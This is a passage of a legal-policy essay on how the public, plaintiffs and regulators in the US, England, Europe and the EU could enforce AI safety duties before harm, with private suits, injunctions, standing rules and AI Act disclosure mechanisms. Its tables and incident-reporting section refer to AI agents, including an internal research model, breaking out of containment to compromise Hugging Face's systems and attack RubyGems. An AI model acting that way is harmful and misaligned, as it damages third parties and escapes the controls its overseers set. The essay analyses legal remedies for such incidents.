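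Proposition 65 is the better model, but it has a poor reputation among businesses. Lawyers' fees make up most of what companies pay in private settlements, and many companies put warnings on products that pose little danger because a label is cheaper than a lawsuit. AI developers could likewise publish long warnings about everything. Claims against them would also be harder to support, because an expert who must certify a claim that a developer skipped a test has nothing to examine, whereas anyone can buy a product and have a laboratory test it for lead. Letting anyone sue would therefore work best alongside a duty to publish.

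| Situation | Right to information | Right to a procedure | Qui tam suit | Suit open to anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly secured weights | The general result of a security audit | A security review before training | If the developer lied about security to a government customer | If the law sets a minimum standard |
| The skipped test | The result, or an admission that there is none | An assessment before internal use | If a government contract required the test | If the law requires the test |
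| The break-in | A report on which systems the agents reached | A containment review before the next test | If the developer lied to a government customer about containment | If the law penalises failures of containment |
| The abandoned framework | A notice of the departure | Consultation before the change | If a government contract required the framework | If the law requires compliance and lets anyone sue |

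### What AI bills have offered

California came close to giving the state strong power to enforce AI safety rules before anyone was harmed. SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to protect a model against theft and write a safety protocol before training began. Earlier drafts gave the attorney general broad power to seek penalties before any harm occurred. After objections from the industry, including from Anthropic, legislators limited penalties to violations that caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could still have sought an injunction without harm or an imminent threat.

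Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the first penalty could have been $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's maximum. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were.

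Even this bill did not give the public a right to sue. Its limit on penalties would also have raised the imminence problem in another form, because the attorney general would have had to prove an imminent threat to penalise a developer for skipping a test if nobody had been hurt.

Later laws and bills that let private people sue tend to require an injury. California's SB 243, signed in 2025, lets only a person injured by a violation sue the operator of a companion chatbot, for at least $1,000 per violation. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would let people sue developers in federal court over harm from defective AI systems. Rhode Island's S 358, also from 2025, proposed to make developers pay for certain injuries to people who had not used the model, even if the developer had been careful. Texas's 2025 AI law instead leaves enforcement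 to the attorney general. The AI LEAD Act and S 358 would do more for a company that has already been hacked than for someone worried about a future hack, and SB 243 would help neither.

### Extra damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes an ordinary injury in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe. Developers would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. He argues that the threat of being sued afterwards is too weak, because a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer and might leave no courts to order payment.

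Suppose a developer's conduct creates a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, which is an expected cost of $100 million. If the same conduct has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a near miss that leads to a lawsuit, the court would have to award $2 billion for the developer to expect to pay $100 million. These figures are invented, and real ones would be so uncertain that the two sides' experts could easily differ by a factor of a thousand.

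The Supreme Court has also limited punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it said few awards of ten or more times the plaintiff's compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If the near miss cost the victim $2 million, an award of nine times that would be $18 million, less than 1% of what Weil's method requires. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case.

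Weil's proposal does not change standing, because somebody must suffer an ordinary injury before suing. Nobody could use it to sue over poorly secured model weights that had not been stolen, or over a skipped test that led to no harm. The proposal could still affect whether injured companies choose to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive said his company could not afford long litigation, but many law firms would take a case with $2 billion at stake in return for a share of any money recovered.

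### Objections to private enforcement

Laws that pay each plaintiff a fixed sum carry a serious risk of overdeterrence. If a law gave $1,000 to everyone who asked for a late safety report, a million requests would cost the developer $1 billion, even if the report contained nothing alarming. A developer might respond by dropping useful research or running fewer tests to have fewer results to publish. The model clause avoids such large payouts because plaintiffs can win only an order to publish. It also discourages developers from skipping tests by making them list the required tests they did not run, although a developer could still promise fewer tests in its framework.

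Weak suits are harder to prevent in this field than in most. A judge can often tell from the complaint that a claim about a visible product is hopeless, but a claim about hidden work may look the same whether it is right or wrong. The law on false patent marking shows how a right to sue can attract weak suits. In the two years before Congress changed that law in 2011, people searched shops for expired patent numbers and filed hundreds of suits, often over harmless mistakes. Congress then allowed only the government to sue for the penalties and limited private suits to people who had suffered a competitive injury. Notice periods and a limit on damages would discourage some weak suits over AI, but they would also make honest ones less attractive.

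The objection about security is strongest for model weights. A report that a developer's weights are easy to copy could lead someone to steal them. An outside auditor could instead confirm privately that the developer had fixed a weakness, and publish the finding afterwards. Lawsuits carry a similar risk, since a rival or a front for a foreign government could sue to get a developer's documents through discovery. Judges can restrict sensitive documents to the other side's lawyers and experts, but every extra copy also has to be protected. A law that gives rights only to people with systems to defend would exclude some of these plaintiffs, but it would also exclude most advocacy groups.

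Separation of powers is mainly an obstacle for Congress. In *Lujan*, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot turn the public's general interest in law enforcement into a right that anyone can enforce in federal court, because enforcing the law is the president's job. In *TransUnion*, the Court applied the same reasoning to suits against private companies, noting that unharmed plaintiffs do not answer to voters. A federal law that let anyone sue over a skipped test would almost certainly fail under these decisions. A right to information is safer because the plaintiff asks for something the law entitles her to receive and does not ask the judge to supervise the developer's work.

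## Suing over risk, and forcing disclosure, outside the United States

Congress cannot give everyone a right to sue an AI developer in federal court, because Article III requires each plaintiff to have an injury. The British Parliament faces no such limit. English law has no separate standing test for suing a company; the plaintiff needs a legal right that the company has violated or is about to violate. But judges in England, Canada and continental Europe also reject claims about remote dangers, often because the plaintiff cannot prove the danger, and hidden development work is no easier to prove there than in California.

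### Injunctions against threatened harm

English courts can forbid a wrong before anyone commits it, using an order called a quia timet injunction (Latin for "because he fears"). In *Fletcher v Bealey* (1885), a paper manufacturer needed clean river water, and the defendants were piling up chemical waste upstream that would eventually leak a foul liquid. The judge required proof of imminent danger and of very substantial damage. He refused the injunction because the defendants might keep the liquid out of the river, or somebody might find a way to make it harmless before it leaked. The manufacturer could sue again when the danger was closer.

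Later judges have turned this into two questions. In *Vastint Leeds v Persons Unknown* (2018), a case about trespassers expected at a building site, the High Court asked:

- whether there was a strong probability that the defendants would violate the plaintiff's rights;
- whether the harm would be so grave and irreparable that damages, and an order made once the violation had begun, would not be enough.

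A person who fears an attack with stolen model weights can easily answer the second question, because no court order can retrieve a copied file. The first is much harder, because her own chance of harm is about 1 in 2 million a year under the invented figures used earlier for stolen weights.

The standard is somewhat flexible. In *Hooper v Rogers* (1974), a man had cut a track into the slope below a farmhouse, and the cut would eventually make the house collapse. The Court of Appeal held that a judge could order repairs although the collapse might be years away, because the required probability depends on what is just between the two sides. That helps a plaintiff whose danger is distant but can be prevented only now, though it does not help much if experts disagree about whether the danger exists. In *Attorney-General v Nottingham Corporation* (1904), the court refused to stop a smallpox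 hospital because the evidence did not establish that the disease would spread through the air to the neighbours.

The plaintiff must also show that the developer, and not only a thief, would wrong her. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), vandals set a fire in an empty cinema that damaged nearby buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner was not liable because it had no reason to expect a fire. A developer that knows hackers want its weights is in a weaker position than that owner, but English judges are generally reluctant to hold one person liable for another's crime. The problem resembles traceability in the United States, but in England it concerns the cause of action rather than standing.

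An English judge could also object that an order to secure the weights is too vague. In *Redland Bricks v Morris* (1969), a brick company's digging had made part of a market garden slip away. The House of Lords cancelled an order to restore support to the land because the order did not specify what work the company had to do. The plaintiff would need an expert to specify the security measures. She would also need a developer over which the court has jurisdiction. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, but she would usually need the court's permission to serve a claim on a company in California.

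The Supreme Court of Canada reached much the same result as *Clapper* without an injury-in-fact rule. In *Operation Dismantle v The Queen* (1985), peace groups challenged Canada's agreement to let the United States test cruise missiles over its territory, arguing that the tests made nuclear war more likely. The court threw out the claim before trial because it depended on how foreign governments would react, which the groups could not prove.

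### The "sufficient interest" test in England

Standing to challenge a public body is much easier to establish in English law than in the United States. Challengers need only a "sufficient interest" in the matter, and a campaigning organisation can have one without being injured itself. In 1993 Greenpeace challenged a regulator's decision to allow tests at a nuclear reprocessing plant at Sellafield, on England's north-west coast. The judge accepted that Greenpeace had a sufficient interest, partly because it had 2,500 supporters in the area and the expertise to present the case well, but he rejected its legal arguments. By contrast, the federal court in Hawaii held that Tamlyn Hunt's expertise and long advocacy did not give him standing to sue OpenAI.

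The High Court went further in 1994, when the World Development Movement, a campaign group, successfully challenged British aid for a dam in Malaysia. The court let it sue partly because nobody else was likely to. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the same argument in the mifepristone case. Lord Reed explained the British view in *Walton v Scottish Ministers* (2012), saying that the rule of law would suffer if nobody could challenge an unlawful act that affects everyone equally.

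In 2022, however, the High Court held that the very broad stated aims of the Good Law Project, a campaign group, were not enough to give it standing to challenge government appointments. The losing side also usually pays the winner's legal costs. But the main difficulty for a person worried about hidden AI work is finding a public decision to challenge. No English law requires a developer to get approval before it trains a model or uses one internally. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, not as a condition of a licence. If Parliament required a licence for training or internal use, the Greenpeace case would be a strong precedent for suing the agency that issued it.

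### Human rights claims over climate and nuclear danger

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, not against companies. An applicant must normally be a victim of the violation and must first have tried the national courts. In *Balmer-Schafroth v Switzerland* (1997), people living near a nuclear power station wanted a court to review the extension of its licence. The European Court held that the Convention gave them no right to a hearing, because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a serious, specific and imminent danger. Americans suing over a risk must also show imminence.

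The Court was more generous to an association in *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland* (2024). Four elderly women and an association of more than 2,000 older women complained that Switzerland was exposing them to dangerous heatwaves by doing too little about climate change. The Court rejected the four women's own complaints because none of them had met the very high standard for individuals, who had to show intense exposure to the effects of climate change and a pressing need for protection.

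The association won without having to show that any member met the standard. It needed to be lawfully established, have the purpose of defending people's rights against climate change, and be genuinely able to represent those affected. It would have lost in a US federal court, because an organisation that sues there for its members needs at least one member who has standing of her own.

The Court said it was making special rules for climate change, and it relied on a large body of agreed science that has no equivalent for AI catastrophes. An association worried about AI could still argue that its case is similar, since the harm would be widespread and perhaps irreversible, and each person's share of the risk is small. In *Cannavacciuolo v Italy* (2025), a case about toxic waste dumped and burned near Naples, the Court refused to extend the new rule to associations, but it let residents of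 the polluted towns complain without proving that the waste had caused a particular illness. By analogy, people near a known source of danger have a better case than an association that speaks for everybody.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered a more direct duty to guard against technological risk in its 1978 *Kalkar* decision. A farmer had challenged the permit for a new type of nuclear reactor near his home, and another court had questioned the law that allowed it. The Constitutional Court upheld the law. It reasoned that the constitution obliges the state to protect life and health, so officials may license a reactor only if the latest science and technology practically rule out serious damage. Citizens must accept the risks that remain, which lie beyond what the court called practical reason, because requiring absolute safety would forbid almost any technology. If new knowledge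 undermines the original decision, the legislature may have to revise the law.

A German resident could use *Kalkar* to argue that her government must regulate dangerous AI, but German courts leave the legislature wide discretion and usually intervene only if it has done nothing or something plainly inadequate. She would also have no permit to challenge, as the farmer in *Kalkar* did, because a developer doesn't need one to train a model. If she won, she would get better regulation, not an order against the developer.

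In the Netherlands, a suitable foundation or association can sue a company to protect other people's shared interests. The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell this way on behalf of Dutch residents. In November 2024 an appeal court agreed that Shell has a duty to help limit dangerous climate change, but refused to order a specific percentage cut in its emissions. Shell had its headquarters in The Hague when the case began, but a group suing a Californian developer would need another connection to the Netherlands, such as threatened damage to Dutch computer systems. It would also have to persuade the court that the developer owed Dutch residents a duty of care.

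### Complaints under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, contains duties that match several of the four example situations. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026.

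Article 85 of the EU AI Act lets any person or organisation complain about a suspected breach, even if they have not been harmed. But the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models. The public can use the tool to complain about some finished AI systems, but not about a developer that skips a test or poorly secures its model's weights.

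| Route | Who can use it | Can it be about a general-purpose model's safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint under Article 85 | Anyone | No |
| Complaint under Article 89(2) | A company that builds its own AI system on the model | Yes, if the model is on the EU market |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the developer | Yes |
| Alert under Article 90 | A panel of scientific experts | Yes, if there is a concrete risk at EU level |

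The whistleblower tool is the most useful of these for uncovering hidden work, because it lets insiders report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management among the tool's intended users. A worried outsider could buy a share in Alphabet to qualify, but a small investor may not count as professionally connected to the company and would have little to report.

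### What the Commission can do

The Commission can act without a complaint. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If it finds serious grounds for concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the market. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information on 29 August. One set covered security, outside testing and the monitoring of models. The Commission did not name the recipients, though one of its vice-presidents reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

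Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

An outsider can hardly ever make the Commission act. Since *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), a person who challenges an EU decision addressed to someone else has generally had to show that it affects her because of something that distinguishes her from everyone else. In *Carvalho v Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries challenged EU climate targets as too weak. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that they had no standing because climate change affects everybody. Under this rule, nobody could sue over a catastrophe that threatened all of Europe. On this point the EU is at least as strict as American federal law.

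People who live in the EU can request the European Commission's records without giving a reason, and can go to court if it refuses. The Commission can withhold records to protect an investigation or a company's commercial interests, so someone who wins in court might still receive very little information about a developer's security.

### Representative actions

The EU's Representative Actions Directive, which covers breaches of the AI Act, lets an approved consumer organisation sue a business in a national court on substantially easier terms than it would face in a US federal court. To get an injunction, the organisation doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost money or that the business was careless. Once it has presented enough evidence to support its case, the court can order the defendant to produce more.

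The Directive applies only if the breach harms or may harm consumers' collective interests. A consumer group could argue that skipping a safety test on a popular chatbot's model meets this condition. The developer would reply that the Act gives the Commission sole power to enforce the duties for general-purpose models, and that a national judge should not decide how to test those models. The two laws do not clearly settle the question. The consumer group's argument is even weaker if no consumer has ever used the model.

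### Whether the AI Act reaches an internal model

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to developers that place a model on the EU market. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to internal use and treats the question as open.

The main argument for coverage is that the Act regulates more than sales. It applies to some AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use. The Commission also interprets "placing on the market" to include a model used for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model to run a chatbot's security checks might therefore be covered, although the Commission's interpretation does not bind the courts.

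However, there are two exceptions, one for AI developed and used solely for scientific research and one for research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. A developer could use both to defend an experiment with a model it never intends to release.

The position is clearer when the developer plans a release. The Commission's guidelines, quoted in PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its large pre-training run, the first and longest stage of training. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the 10^25 threshold. The Commission can therefore learn of a future product before the public does, but it may never learn of a dangerous model that the company permanently keeps in-house.

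### The gap in incident reporting

The same uncertainty affects the duty to report accidents. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a research organisation, argues that the Act may not have clearly required OpenAI to tell the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, though OpenAI did so.

Article 55 requires developers to report "serious incidents". The Act defines that term for AI systems, meaning finished applications, and its drafters did not adapt the definition when they later added rules for general-purpose models. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

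- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Of these, only harm to property plausibly fits the break-in, and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The agents copied data and took over servers, but did not physically damage anything.

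The Commission has tried to fill the gap by reading the term to include serious cybersecurity breaches. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI signed uses similar wording. LawAI finds this reading persuasive because the duty is meant to warn regulators about dangerous models. It thinks the reading covers attacks by a model as well as attacks on one. However, neither document binds the courts, and a developer that wanted to avoid disclosure could rely on the narrower definition.

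The second gap concerns internal models, such as the research model behind much of the attack. LawAI therefore relies on the role of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released on 9 July, two days before the agents compromised Hugging Face's live systems. Because Sol's involvement brought the incident within the Act, a proper report would also have had to cover the research model. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI might have had no duty to report.

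A Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that OpenAI filed no formal report on the attack on RubyGems in May. OpenAI may not have broken the law, because it is unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report. LawAI wants the Commission to clarify the definition of a reportable incident and to consider covering internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU. It also suggests protecting developers from penalties if they report. That would encourage openness, but a complete exemption would let a careless developer avoid a fine by reporting the incident. None of these changes would give the public a right to see the reports.

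### Making a developer hand over evidence

English courts can order a company to disclose documents before a lawsuit begins. The applicant must show that she and the company may well become opponents in a case, that the company would have to disclose the documents in that case, and that early disclosure would save costs, help settle the dispute or help the court deal with it fairly. The English rule is more generous than U.S. federal Rule 27 because she need not already know what the documents say. But she must identify a claim that the documents would help to resolve, and she normally pays the company's costs of responding.

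Two EU proposals from 2022 included ways to help people get evidence from AI companies. The EU adopted one, the revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so the maker must pay for damage caused by a defect even if the maker was careful. In February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the other proposal, the AI Liability Directive, because it saw no prospect of agreement.

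| | Revised Product Liability Directive | Withdrawn AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| When a court can order disclosure | After the person sues | Before or after she sues |
| What she must show | Enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible | The same, and before suing, that the company had refused her request |
| Which AI it covers | AI that the maker has placed on the market or put into service | AI systems the AI Act classes as high-risk |
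| What harm it covers | Death, injury, and damage to private property or data | Any damage that national law compensates |
| If the company disobeys | The court presumes a defect | The court presumes a breach of the duty of care |

The revised directive could help a patient injured when an AI system fails, but it would not help Hugging Face, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover property used exclusively for work. Someone injured by a stolen model would also have trouble claiming if the developer had never released the model, since a maker can avoid liability by proving that it did not put the product on the market or into service.

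The withdrawn directive would have eased the circular problem that American plaintiffs face in getting evidence. A person who suspected that a hospital's diagnostic software had injured her could have asked for its records before deciding whether to sue. But she would still have had to plausibly claim that a particular high-risk system had caused damage. Most unreleased models would not have counted as high-risk, and a person who suspected only that a developer had skipped a test would have had no damage to claim for.
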